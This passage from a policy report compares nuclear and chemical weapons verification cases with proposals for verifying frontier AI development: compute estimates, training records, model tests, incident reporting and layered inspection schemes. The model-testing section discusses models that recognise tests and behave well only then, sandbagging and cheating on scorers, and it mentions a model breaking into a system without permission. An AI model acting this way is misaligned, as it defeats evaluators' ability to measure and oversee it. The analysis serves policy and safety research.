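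The United States had its statement circulated as an official Conference on Disarmament document, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). In a statement the same day (CTBTO, 2026), Floyd replied that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. He also gave the network's detection threshold and explained that the means of dealing with smaller explosions were not yet available.

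China relied on the first half of this answer when Li Song told the media on 11 February that Floyd's statement "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless. The statement did not show this, because the network could have missed an explosion of the size the Americans alleged.

According to Liang, Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, said on 17 February that the alleged test took place at 09:18 GMT and had a magnitude of about 2.75. Floyd issued a second statement that day confirming the two very small events at 09:18, which was consistent with his first statement but much more informative. If he had mentioned the events in his first statement, on 6 February, China would have found it harder to present that statement as clearing it of the allegation.

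No other government had confirmed the accusation by then, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), a bulletin from a Polish research institute. Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that on 23 February in Geneva, Yeaw presented details he described as newly declassified.

Rombach sets out the case for an explosion. The main record came from Makanchi in Kazakhstan, a station near the Chinese border that negotiators had upgraded in 1996. He thinks the signal resembles neither a natural earthquake nor a typical mining blast. The 12-second gap would fit an explosion in a cavity that then collapsed. The State Department estimates the apparent yield at 10 tonnes. Correcting for a cavity multiplies this by 20 to 40, giving 200 to 400 tonnes, which Rombach considers too large for a permitted experiment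 with conventional explosives.

The multiplication is the weak step because it assumes that the explosion took place in a suitable cavity, which is part of what the accusers need to show. Without a cavity, the estimate stays at 10 tonnes, which conventional explosives could easily account for. The estimate also depends on the cavity's shape. Kitov cites experiments with chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities, where the reduction was only about 5 to 10 times, which would put the yield at 50 to 100 tonnes. Rombach himself calls the evidence inconclusive, although he thinks China's failure to offer a convincing explanation makes the accusation more credible.

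The published locations do not settle whether the two events could have been an explosion and a collapse in the same cavity. The coordinates in the CTBTO statement are about 60 kilometres apart, which would rule this out if they were exact. But locations for such weak events can be far off, and the statement included no margin of error. If the American magnitude scale is comparable with the CTBTO's, the waves were about one-twentieth the size of those from North Korea's first test.

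Using 76 past events as templates, Kitov searched the network's records from 21 to 23 June 2020 for signals of a similar shape, in an area extending well beyond the test site. This method can find events about ten times weaker than routine processing can. The search produced 30 candidate events, 12 of them on 22 June. Two-thirds of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00, which suggests mining and other industrial work.

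The reviewed bulletin for that day contained only one event in the area. It had magnitude 3.87 and occurred at 10:38, more than an hour after the time Yeaw gave. Kitov considers it too strong to be the alleged test. He also estimates that in this part of Asia the bulletin is complete only down to about magnitude 4, so the absence of a 2.75 event is very weak evidence that none occurred.

His results are a useful lead but inconclusive. Software generated the candidates, analysts have not reviewed them, and he does not give their individual times, so a reader cannot tell whether any match the events at 09:18. The method also works best with a template from almost the same place as the event, and there might not be one for a test in a new tunnel.

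Neither of Floyd's statements mentions radioactive particles or gases, which would have been the best evidence of a nuclear explosion. Their absence is weaker evidence against an explosion if the ground is unlikely to leak, and according to CSIS, the Lop Nur site is in a salt lake and geologically suited to a muffled test.

### An inspection nobody can request

Once the treaty is in force, a state could ask China for clarification and then request an on-site inspection. The treaty organisation's governing body would decide whether to send a team, but that body does not exist yet, and the Preparatory Commission cannot take its place. Inspectors at Lop Nur could look for a collapsed cavity and take gas and rock samples, which a seismometer in Kazakhstan cannot do.

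Until the treaty is in force, the Commission can only practise inspections. It has a list of about 240 trained stand-in inspectors, and in 2026 it held a large exercise in Namibia, the first on that scale since one in Jordan in 2014. Sri Lanka had agreed to host the exercise but withdrew in February 2025. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part, including Russians. Some played the inspectors, and others played the inspected state or the governments making the accusation. The organisers planted evidence for the inspectors to find, without using nuclear material.

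Voluntary visits are the only available substitute. VCDNP (2026), a briefing from a Vienna research centre, recommended that the nuclear powers consult each other and agree on confidence-building measures at their former test sites. Rombach reports that the Biden administration invited observers from the other four recognised nuclear powers to the American test site in Nevada, but that China and Russia declined.

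A visit to Lop Nur now would reveal less than a visit in the summer of 2020 would have. Inspectors would look for gases such as argon-37, which forms when neutrons from a nuclear explosion hit calcium in the surrounding rock. Half of it decays every 35 days, so any argon-37 from June 2020 had disappeared long before the United States made its accusation. Drilling might still reach longer-lived traces, if China allowed it and the inspectors knew where to drill.

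## Provisional rights of access and how they end

In 2019 Russia could call its data deliveries voluntary because no agreement clearly required them. Governments that want firmer access before a treaty is in force can rely on the duties that come with signing it, agree to apply it provisionally, or write a separate memorandum.

| Instrument | What the state owes | How it can leave |
|---|---|---|
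| Signature (Article 18) | To avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose | By making clear that it does not intend to become a party |
| Provisional application (Article 25) | To carry out the provisions it has agreed to apply | By notifying the other states that it does not intend to become a party, unless they have agreed on different terms |
| Political memorandum | To do what the text promises, as a matter of good faith | At any time, at a political cost |

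The two articles belong to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies how treaties work.

### What the three instruments require

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a state that has signed a treaty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but it does not give anyone a right to data. A state can end this duty by stating in a letter that it does not intend to join the treaty. The United States did so in 2002, when it told the United Nations that it did not intend to join the International Criminal Court, whose statute it had signed.

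For a state that has ratified, the duty lasts only as long as entry into force is not "unduly delayed". After thirty years, a state that has ratified the test ban could argue that its duty has lapsed, while a state that has only signed could not use that argument.

The UN Secretary-General, who is the depositary of many treaties, also allows a state to withdraw its ratification until the treaty enters into force. Arms Control Law's *Palestine’s withdrawal of its instrument of accession to the CWC (Part 2)* quotes this practice.

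Article 25 goes further, because a state that applies a treaty provisionally has to carry out the provisions concerned. The treaty itself may provide for provisional application, or the states may agree to it in some other way. A guide in the UN General Assembly's *Provisional application of treaties* lists other ways, including a separate treaty, a resolution adopted at a conference, and a declaration by one state that the others accept.

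The article sets no notice period for leaving, but states can agree on one. The protocol that provisionally applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade from 1948 let a government leave on sixty days' notice. Unless the states agree otherwise, leaving does not cancel obligations that arose while the arrangement was running, so a state that owed six months of records when it left would still legally owe them.

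A political memorandum can be as detailed as a treaty and can start at once, since it does not have to wait for parliaments. It is also the easiest of the three to abandon or dilute. (The access that AI companies give to outside evaluators is revocable in much the same way.)

### The Wyoming memorandum, 1989

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to try out the Chemical Weapons Convention's methods on each other while negotiators in Geneva were still drafting it. Their foreign ministers, James Baker and Eduard Shevardnadze, signed a memorandum in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, on 23 September 1989. The United States had wanted such an agreement since 1984, according to the FAS fact sheet *U.S.-Russian Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding on Chemical Weapons* (1996).

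In Phase I, which ended in February 1991, the two sides exchanged general data and visited facilities that the host had chosen. In Phase II, they were to exchange detailed data and check each other's figures through inspections.

The detailed exchange was due in the spring of 1992, before the convention was complete, but the two governments did not finish it until June 1994, seventeen months after the convention opened for signature. The original plan also provided for five inspections of declared facilities and ten "challenge" inspections, which could take place at undeclared sites.

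According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994), the US government decided in March 1993 to cut the plan's fifteen inspections to ten and drop the undeclared sites. It hoped this would get the process moving. American officials had also become uneasy about how far the inspections would reach, and government lawyers could not promise Russian inspectors access to private companies without new legislation.

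Russia still objected, mainly to the number of inspections, according to GAO (1994), a report by Congress's audit office. In November the United States cut the number again, to five. The final procedures, signed in January 1994, allowed each side two routine inspections, one trial challenge inspection and two further challenge inspections, all at sites on the other side's list. Inspections of this kind can show that a declared figure is wrong, but they don't allow inspectors to visit a site that the host has left off the list.

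The main dispute was over the size of the Soviet stockpile. In 1989 the Soviet Union declared 40,000 tons of chemical agent, and Russia repeated the figure in October 1993. The United States had about 31,000 tons. Earlier American intelligence estimates contradicted the Soviet figure, as did three Russian scientists who spoke out after the Soviet Union collapsed. In January 1996 the Jamestown Foundation's *U.S. Reveals Size of Chemical Weapons Stockpile* still described the Soviet figure as "much disputed in the West".

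The two governments also disagreed about binary weapons, which combine two chemicals to form a nerve agent. American officials and Russian dissidents believed that Russia had a programme to develop them, which Moscow had not admitted. CISSM's *A History of Soviet and Russian Chemical Weapons* (2019) reports that in bilateral talks in 1994 Russia acknowledged developing the Novichok nerve agents and presented the work as legitimate. Russia never declared them under the convention. If this account is right, American officials learned more from the private talks than other governments later learned from Russia's formal declaration.

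The Senate committee concluded, reasonably, that Russia "may have something to hide", but its report also describes analysts who blamed confusion and rivalry between Russian agencies. The United States had little reason to complain about losing the challenge inspections of undeclared sites, since it had offered to give them up. GAO pointed out that Russia was not violating any existing obligation on developing or destroying chemical weapons, because neither the convention nor a separate 1990 destruction agreement was in force.

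The most troubling claim came from dissidents, who said that Russia had secretly destroyed some of its weapons. The Senate committee thought this might have been an attempt to get rid of undeclared stocks before inspectors could find them. In that case, the remaining weapons could match the declaration, and the inspectors of 1994 could not have measured the original stockpile.

The two governments kept renegotiating the memorandum until it contained little that either could object to, and neither withdrew from it. The inspections still gave both sides practice, and the Senate committee expected them to build some confidence. But GAO judged that the convention had not benefited as much as planners had expected, because the trial came too late to inform the negotiations.

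### Syria, 2013

Syria let inspectors in much faster. On 21 August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed many people in Ghouta, near Damascus. InDepthNews' *Syria Starts Abandoning Chemical Weapons* reports that a coalition led by the United States and France threatened air strikes, while the Syrian government blamed the rebels. On 14 September the United States and Russia agreed on a framework for eliminating Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria joined the convention the same day.

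Under the rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, Syria's membership would take effect on 14 October 2013, thirty days after it acceded. Syria declared that it would apply the convention provisionally until then. *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), a decision by the executive council of the OPCW, which runs the convention, records that no member state objected. The council adopted the decision on 27 September, and the first inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October.

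Provisional application therefore gave the inspectors 13 extra days. Those days mattered because the council wanted Syria to destroy its production equipment by 1 November, but provisional application alone does not explain the speed. The convention had been in force for sixteen years, so an inspectorate with trained staff and agreed procedures already existed. Syria's main ally supported the plan, and Syria faced a credible threat of force if it refused. A panel on a weapon that no treaty covers would start with none of these advantages.

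The council also required more than the convention normally does. Syria had to allow inspectors into "any and all sites" immediately, and the organisation had to visit every facility on Syria's list within thirty days. Any member state could name further sites for inspection. If the organisation's director reported a delay, the council would meet within 24 hours and consider taking the matter to the UN Security Council.

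The convention has no clause on provisional application, so the arrangement depended on Syria's declaration and the other members' acceptance. International lawyers regard this route as exceptional and look for express acceptance. The other members were silent at first, but the executive council then endorsed Syria's request and stated that its decision created no precedent.

Syria could not easily have ended its obligations. In theory a state can end provisional application by announcing that it will not become a party, but Syria had already joined, and its membership was due to take effect within days. After that, Syria would have had to give 90 days' notice to withdraw from the convention. The Security Council had also adopted a resolution requiring Syria to cooperate, which would have remained binding even if Syria had left the convention.

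Even with these rights, the inspectors depended on Syria's account of what it owned. The first team's tasks included obtaining a "fuller and more precise disclosure", according to OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council at its Thirty-Third Meeting* (2013). Syria then amended its declaration several times. Arms Control Law's *Gradually making sense of Syria’s CW declarations* reports that an amendment of 14 July, nine months after the convention took effect for Syria, added a plant for making the poison ricin.

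Syria's declared chemicals had left the country by June 2014. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. The inspectors had helped remove a dangerous stockpile, but a right to visit any site is of limited use when nobody outside the government knows which sites to visit.

### Why states did not apply the test ban provisionally

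Supporters of the CTBT have suggested applying it provisionally as well. The states that have ratified it would show that the treaty works and that inspectors can verify compliance, which might persuade the others to join. Aust, Asada and colleagues (2008) advised against the idea in *A New Look at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, although they favour the treaty.

Provisional application had encouraging precedents. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade operated provisionally for decades from 1948 without ever entering into force, and states applied the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe provisionally before it became binding. The CTBT, however, has no clause on provisional application. Bauer and O'Reilly, two officials of the treaty's secretariat writing in a personal capacity, note that states would need some other way to agree, such as a special conference.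 Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties refers to agreement among the "negotiating States", which included India, an opponent of the CTBT.

Ownership was a bigger obstacle. The stations and the data centre belong to the Preparatory Commission, whose members include states that have not ratified the treaty, such as the United States and China. The ratifying states cannot take over this equipment without their consent. Aust and colleagues thought the non-ratifying states would refuse, and might stop paying or withhold data from the stations on their territory, which could have weakened the monitoring system the ratifying states were trying to strengthen.

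Provisional application would also have added little to what the network already does. The network mainly lacks on-site inspection, and the willing states would have had to build a second organisation for that at great expense. Russia was unlikely to accept inspectors while the United States and China stayed outside the arrangement, and inspections limited to willing states would not have reached the countries that worried everyone else most.

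Aust and colleagues recommended simpler steps, such as paying contributions on time and creating a voluntary fund to run the data centre around the clock. They also reported that some states, including China, did not want others to get the full benefits of the network without committing to the treaty. This is an odd bargaining position for China, which had not ratified the treaty itself, though it would be reasonable for a state that had.

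Syria's case was easier than the CTBT's because one state was joining an organisation that already had full powers. With the CTBT, a group of states would have had to create those powers while several of the most important states stayed out.

### Iran and the withheld recordings

Iran offers the best evidence of what happens when provisional access ends. Like most countries, it has a safeguards agreement in force with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. This agreement lets inspectors account for uranium and other nuclear material. An Additional Protocol gives them more information and access to more places, often at 24 hours' notice. Iran signed a protocol in 2003 and applied it voluntarily, but never ratified it. It stopped applying the protocol in February 2006, after the IAEA's board referred its nuclear programme to the Security Council.

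Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to apply the protocol provisionally from 16 January 2016 and to seek its ratification about eight years after the deal was adopted. The deal also let the IAEA monitor the workshops where Iran made parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The protocol does not require permanent cameras in such workshops, so this monitoring depended on the deal, which was a political commitment and not a treaty.

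The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits on enrichment in 2019 but kept the monitoring in place. In December 2020, after the killing of a leading Iranian nuclear scientist, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to end the extra access unless sanctions were lifted. On 15 February 2021, Iran told the IAEA that it would end that access on 23 February, giving the inspectors eight days' notice.

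Iran relied on its new law and on the American breach of the deal to end provisional application of the protocol. It did not give the kind of notice Article 25 describes, which would have been an announcement that it would never ratify. Lawyers can argue about whether Iran's approach was proper, but proving it improper would not have restored the inspectors' access.

Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, flew to Tehran and reached a temporary understanding on 21 February. The cameras would keep recording for up to three months, and Iran would hold the recordings. If sanctions were lifted, the inspectors would receive them. Iran said it would otherwise erase them.

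Leaving the cameras on was better for the inspectors than switching them off, because the images might later let them fill the gap in their records. In the meantime they could not see the images, which gave Iran something to bargain with. The two sides extended the understanding by a month in May and let it lapse in June. In September they agreed that inspectors could service the cameras and replace the memory cards, but the used cards would stay in Iran under both sides' seals.

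By then part of the record had already been lost. In June 2021 an attack, which Iran blamed on Israel, damaged a centrifuge workshop in Karaj, and Iran removed the four IAEA cameras there. One had been destroyed, and its storage card was missing when Iran showed the remains to the inspectors. Iran did not agree to new cameras until December, so the IAEA did not record the workshop for nearly six months. Because the inspectors had not been receiving the images, they could not have noticed a camera problem as it happened.

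On 8 June 2022 the IAEA's board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran responded by removing 27 cameras and other equipment installed under the 2015 nuclear deal, but left in place the cameras required by its ordinary safeguards agreement. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, warned that unless the monitoring resumed within three or four weeks, the agency would not be able to reconstruct what had happened. The monitoring did not resume in time. Iran let the IAEA reinstall some cameras in 2023, but again kept the recordings.

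The IAEA later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge (an unbroken record from a verified starting point) about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, centrifuge rotors and bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. The agency said it would not be possible to restore that continuity.

### Gaps in a baseline

The reason is easiest to see with centrifuges. Let *C*₀ be the number at the last verified count, *P* the number built since, and *L* the number broken or scrapped. If inspectors return and the state shows them *V* machines, the number still missing is

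*H* = *C*₀ + *P* − *L* − *V*.

The inspectors know *C*₀ and can count *V*. If nobody recorded production, they have only the state's word for *P*, and usually for *L* as well.

A workshop that can make up to ten centrifuges a day could make anywhere from none to 5,000 during 500 days without monitoring. A state that has hidden 2,000 of them can show inspectors the same halls and paperwork as a state that has hidden none. Inspectors may narrow the range by comparing invoices for raw materials, interviewing staff and looking for wear on the machine tools, but a state that has planned to deceive them will have prepared for these checks.

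The problem was smaller for uranium, because inspectors still had access under the ordinary safeguards agreement and could weigh and sample the declared stock. Inspectors who arrive late can measure material that still exists if they know where it is, but they need a record made at the time to know how much a factory produced, or how large a stockpile was before its owner destroyed part of it.

A missing seismic record is often easier to replace than a missing recording from the Iranian workshops, because stations in other countries may have recorded the same waves. No other instruments monitored the workshops. The workshop recordings were therefore the most valuable, and they were also the easiest for Iran to withhold.

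If Iran handed over every recording now, the IAEA could review footage from February 2021 to June 2022, apart from the months missing at Karaj, and footage from the cameras reinstalled in 2023. No recordings exist for the months in between. The IAEA would still have to set a new baseline, which could miss any centrifuges built and hidden during that gap.

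## What a panel for frontier AI could observe

Unlike an underground explosion, a computer training an AI model sends out no signal that a foreign station could record. A panel for frontier AI would be more like the inspectors in Iran's centrifuge workshops, who depended on their host's cooperation.

Data centres are the closest equivalent to a seismogram, because outsiders can see the buildings and their power supplies. An article in War on the Rocks calls computing resources "moderately transparent" for this reason, and adds that an agreement could compel the owner of a known data centre to produce logs of how its computing resources were used. A panel could also ask for training records, test finished models and collect incident reports.

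### Chips, buildings and power

Compute means the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model, or the hardware that performs them. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, describes compute as one of the most promising things to verify, partly because nobody can build a frontier model without it. It is also easier to trace than code or data, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a summary of the brief, and a small number of manufacturers supply much of the hardware.

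Chip makers know how many chips they have sold and to whom. Operators know where the chips are, and power companies know how much electricity each site draws. Anyone can buy satellite images that show a new building and its cooling equipment. Harack, Trager and colleagues think states can learn roughly what a rival has invested in compute and power without the rival's help (*Verification for International AI Governance*, University of Oxford, 2025). They cannot reliably learn what the chips are doing.

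Inspectors allowed into a data centre could count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say this could start immediately. They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow.

A chip could also help prove its location by replying to messages from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, but a state that extracted the key could send the same reply from another machine.

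Chip counts miss any hardware that a state has smuggled or hidden. They also become less informative as developers get better at training one model across several sites, because twenty centres with 5,000 chips each are much less conspicuous than one centre with 100,000. Counting chips could also expose two secrets, a state's total capacity and the location of computers that its military or intelligence services use.

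### Estimating the size of a training run

The compute of a training run is

*C* = *N* × *P* × *U* × *t*,

where *N* is the number of chips, *P* is the maximum number of operations each can perform per second, and *t* is the time in seconds. *U* is the utilisation, the share of the maximum that the chips actually achieve. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

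Take 100,000 chips at 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

*C* = 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

An observer who has counted the chips may not know their utilisation. At 25% the total would be 1.9 × 10²⁶, and at 50% it would be 3.9 × 10²⁶. If an agreement set a limit of 3 × 10²⁶, the observer could not tell from the chip count alone whether the total was above or below it.

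The other quantities are uncertain too. Many AI chips perform about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so *P* depends on which format the developer's software uses. If the chips were used to answer users' questions for half of the 90 days, the estimate for the training run would fall to about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

A power meter would show when the chips were busy, but not directly what they were doing. Scher and Thiergart expect that classifying the work from power use alone would be difficult if a state were trying to deceive the inspectors. Temporary access to the code would help inspectors calibrate their readings, as seismologists do, by giving them power data from jobs whose content they knew.

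The estimate is more useful for showing what a site could not have done. At the same utilisation, a site with 1,000 of these chips would need almost 25 years to perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

### Why equal compute does not mean equal capability

The panel could not reliably infer a model's capability from an exact compute figure alone, because a developer with better data or more efficient algorithms can get a much more capable model from the same number of operations. This resembles the Kazakhstan problem, where one seismic magnitude corresponded to different yields in different rock. If a developer needs only a third of the operations a competitor needs for the same result, its run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations is equivalent to the competitor's run of 9.3 × 10²⁶.

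The geology of Kazakhstan stayed the same from one nuclear test to the next, but algorithms keep improving. A fixed limit on computing operations therefore permits more capable models every year, and developers have commercial reasons to hide how much their algorithms have improved.

The figure usually covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further for particular tasks, and some models use a lot of compute while answering. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pretraining but accept that states may later have to cover these other uses of compute.

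### Training records

Training records include the developer's code and data, logs of the training run, and checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model saved along the way. These records could show how much compute a run used and what went into the model. The developer holds almost all of them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety.

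Governments can sometimes demand more. Chinese regulators may inspect the training data and algorithms behind a service offered to the public, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. But these inspections do not give foreign scientists access.

A panel would also have to find out whether the records were genuine. One method is to load a checkpoint, repeat a short stretch of the training with the declared code and data, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. The panel need not repeat the whole run. If a developer has forged 5% of the stretches and the panel picks 60 at random, it has a 95% chance of picking at least one forgery:

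1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The panel could pick a forged stretch and still not recognise it as forged. Two honest runs can differ slightly because computers round numbers and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. The panel therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a cheat can try to stay within that tolerance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND Corporation working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), lists detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an open research problem.

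Records cannot reveal a run that the developer never declared. They also contain the industry's most valuable secrets, since the code and data would help a competitor build a similar model, and a final checkpoint is the model itself.

### Tests of models

Tests show more directly than compute whether a model can do what governments worry about, such as help someone make a pathogen or break into a network. Developers hold the unreleased models, but anyone can test a public one. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the two companies nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models again in 2026.

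A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model does something forbidden in 2% of ordinary tasks but behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and that it recognises 90% of tests. It will misbehave in only 0.2% of tests. A panel that runs 500 tests has a 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong, whereas it would almost certainly catch the same model if the model could not recognise tests. Running 50,000 tests would measure the 0.2% rate very precisely, but the panel would be just as wrong about ordinary use. This is a systematic error, like the wrong geological correction that made legal Soviet nuclear tests look like violations.

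Governments and developers both take seriously the risk that models will deceive their evaluators. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which is guidance, not law, lists this risk. Harack and colleagues include "sandbagging", when a model deliberately does worse than it can, among the open challenges in testing.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, also become less useful as models improve. Once every new model answers nearly all the questions correctly, the scores no longer show which model is more capable or by how much. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, points out in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 period were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4. A panel therefore could not rely on one benchmark for twenty years, the way seismologists can rely on one instrument.

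The scoring rule can matter as much as the model. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time and the attempts are independent, it scores 20% with one attempt and 89% if any success in ten attempts counts. Both numbers are correct, but the first may be more relevant to an ordinary user and the second to an attacker who can keep trying. A scorer that checks only the final answer may also reward a model for cheating. Hiscott and Hendrycks report on a new benchmark that measures how often models cheat.

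A test that finds a dangerous capability is therefore stronger evidence than one that finds none. A model that completes a dangerous task without cheating has shown that it can, but a model that fails might have succeeded with more attempts, better tools or a test it was less likely to recognize as one.

Tests reveal the weaknesses of a developer's model, and a government that tests for knowledge of biological weapons may also reveal what it considers dangerous. Despite these risks to secrecy, governments could cooperate on testing without giving each other their models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, proposes that the United States and China share methods of testing for dangerous capabilities through their official dialogue or, for less sensitive matters, through talks between private experts.

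### Incident records

Incident records, held by developers and victims, describe what happened outside the laboratory or when a test went wrong, for example when a model broke into a system without permission. They are useful because they can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for.

After their summit in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments appeared to have agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, object that companies in neither country now supply the information it would need. No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, although some states have passed reporting laws. The voluntary White House accord, which leading companies signed that month, does not require reports to regulators or set reporting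 deadlines. The Chinese government has broad authority over its technology companies, but several agencies share the oversight.

Counting reports can also mislead. Suppose one company has 40 incidents, notices 80% of them and reports half of those it notices. It will file 16 reports. A careless company has 100 incidents, notices 20% of them and also reports half of those. It will file 10 reports and look safer. A panel would need to know how each company searches for incidents before comparing the totals.

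A detailed report may help attackers repeat the incident, or identify a customer or a weakness the company has not yet fixed. A panel could receive such details in confidence and publish only the type of failure, though this would make its conclusions harder for outsiders to check.

### The verification proposals of 2025 and 2026

Researchers have proposed several ways to check what a data centre is doing without copying its secrets. Baker and colleagues concentrate on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They divide the task into checking the uses of compute that a state declares and making sure that there are no undeclared ones. Six "layers" of verification, which they consider largely independent, would help with both:

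1. Security features inside the chips record traces of what the chips have done, for confidential analysis.
2. Network taps, devices that both sides have examined, intercept the data passing between chips. A trusted computer then checks whether the traffic fits the declared work.
3. Sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, help estimate how much computing took place. Inspectors repeat parts of the declared work and check whether the declared jobs add up to that total.
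4. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
6. National intelligence agencies collect evidence of their own.

The third layer works like an audit of chip-hours. A centre with 100,000 chips provides 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If a state can account for 95% of them, the other 5% would be enough for a hidden run of about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations at 40% utilisation. If the state could link ten such centres, it could hide a run of about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

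Six layers should catch more violations than one layer would. If each had an even chance of exposing a violation and they were independent, all six would miss it one time in 64. But a government that had frightened its engineers into silence would probably weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, so the real chance of missing a violation could be much higher.

The staff-based layers need the least preparation. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as ready to implement, although their effectiveness is unclear. They expect that states could get around the technical layers until research and infrastructure have advanced substantially.

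An interim panel could not use all the layers that are ready. Few governments would let foreigners recruit informants among their engineers, and intelligence agencies seldom show rivals their sources. The remaining option is interviews, which would probably take place with the employer's permission and perhaps with a company lawyer present.

The Oxford report proposes instead that states install simple verification hardware in their data centres and build a "mutually verified data center", whose equipment and software both sides have examined. This centre would run agreed checks on confidential material and release only the results. It could be in a neutral country.

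Harack and colleagues make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can train a model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency and that militaries will use AI for secret work. They still conclude that states, which cannot yet verify rules for data-centre computation, could do so after five years of serious effort. But they expect verification of AI in mobile weapons to remain limited.

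Some agreements are already considered verifiable. States can pool resources for a common project, because a shared institution normally gives its members enough information to see how it uses those resources. They can also share knowledge about AI risks if the sender can tolerate possible misuse. An interim panel would mostly do these two things, so it could start before anyone knew how to verify a limit on training.

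*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and British researchers, distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. These names suggest, respectively, people who examine a developer's conduct, technical evidence that a particular claim is true, and hardware or facilities that make checking possible. The paper treats the three as complementary, with methods that vary in maturity.

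It also discusses how to turn broad aims into checkable claims. A panel could investigate the claim that "this data centre carried out no training run above 3 × 10²⁶ operations in March", for example, whereas "this model is safe" is too vague. The paper does not represent the position of either government, and its researchers say that practical arrangements will require more testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry. Still, a draft on which Chinese and American researchers already agree is a better starting point for a panel than a proposal from one side.

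The table sets the researchers' views on readiness beside the most plausible use before a treaty.

| Method | Readiness according to its proponents | Plausible use before a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Possible immediately with access (Scher and Thiergart) | At sites that a state volunteers |
| Interviews | Relatively simple, effectiveness unclear (Baker and colleagues) | With the consent of the state and the company |
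| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to implement, effectiveness unclear (Baker and colleagues) | Within a country, but hardly by an international panel |
| Secure processor fitted to existing chips | One version could be designed and tested in under two years (Scher and Thiergart) | Trials on a small number of chips |
| Network taps and power sensors | Unsolved technical problems (Baker and colleagues) | Trials with declared, unclassified work |
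| Security features inside chips | Some versions already common, severe security challenges remain (Baker and colleagues) | Tests where little is at stake |
| Mutually verified data centre and hardware on site | A few years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) | A prototype |

Harack and colleagues write of "major investments" in developing and installing the equipment. Baker and colleagues mention expenses such as replacing insecure chips, manufacturing sensors and building separate trusted clusters. A panel would have to produce firmer cost figures, as the Group of Scientific Experts did for its data centres.

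Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler technical measure. Chips that train a model together must exchange a lot of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. Inspectors could therefore leave fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and allow only a slow connection to the outside. A centre with 100,000 chips would have about 780 such groups, which could serve users but not efficiently train a large model together. States could probably do this with minor changes to existing technology and without showing inspectors any code. But it restricts what owners can do with their chips, so few would accept it before a treaty, except perhaps as a trial.

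### Perplexity as a common measure

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and exceed them only after reaching a specified safety milestone. One such milestone could be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He published OpenAI's measurements to start the process. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that developers usually treat such figures as trade secrets. Business Standard reports that he did not specify a first limit or a date.

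Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The text is cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability for each possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *n* tokens

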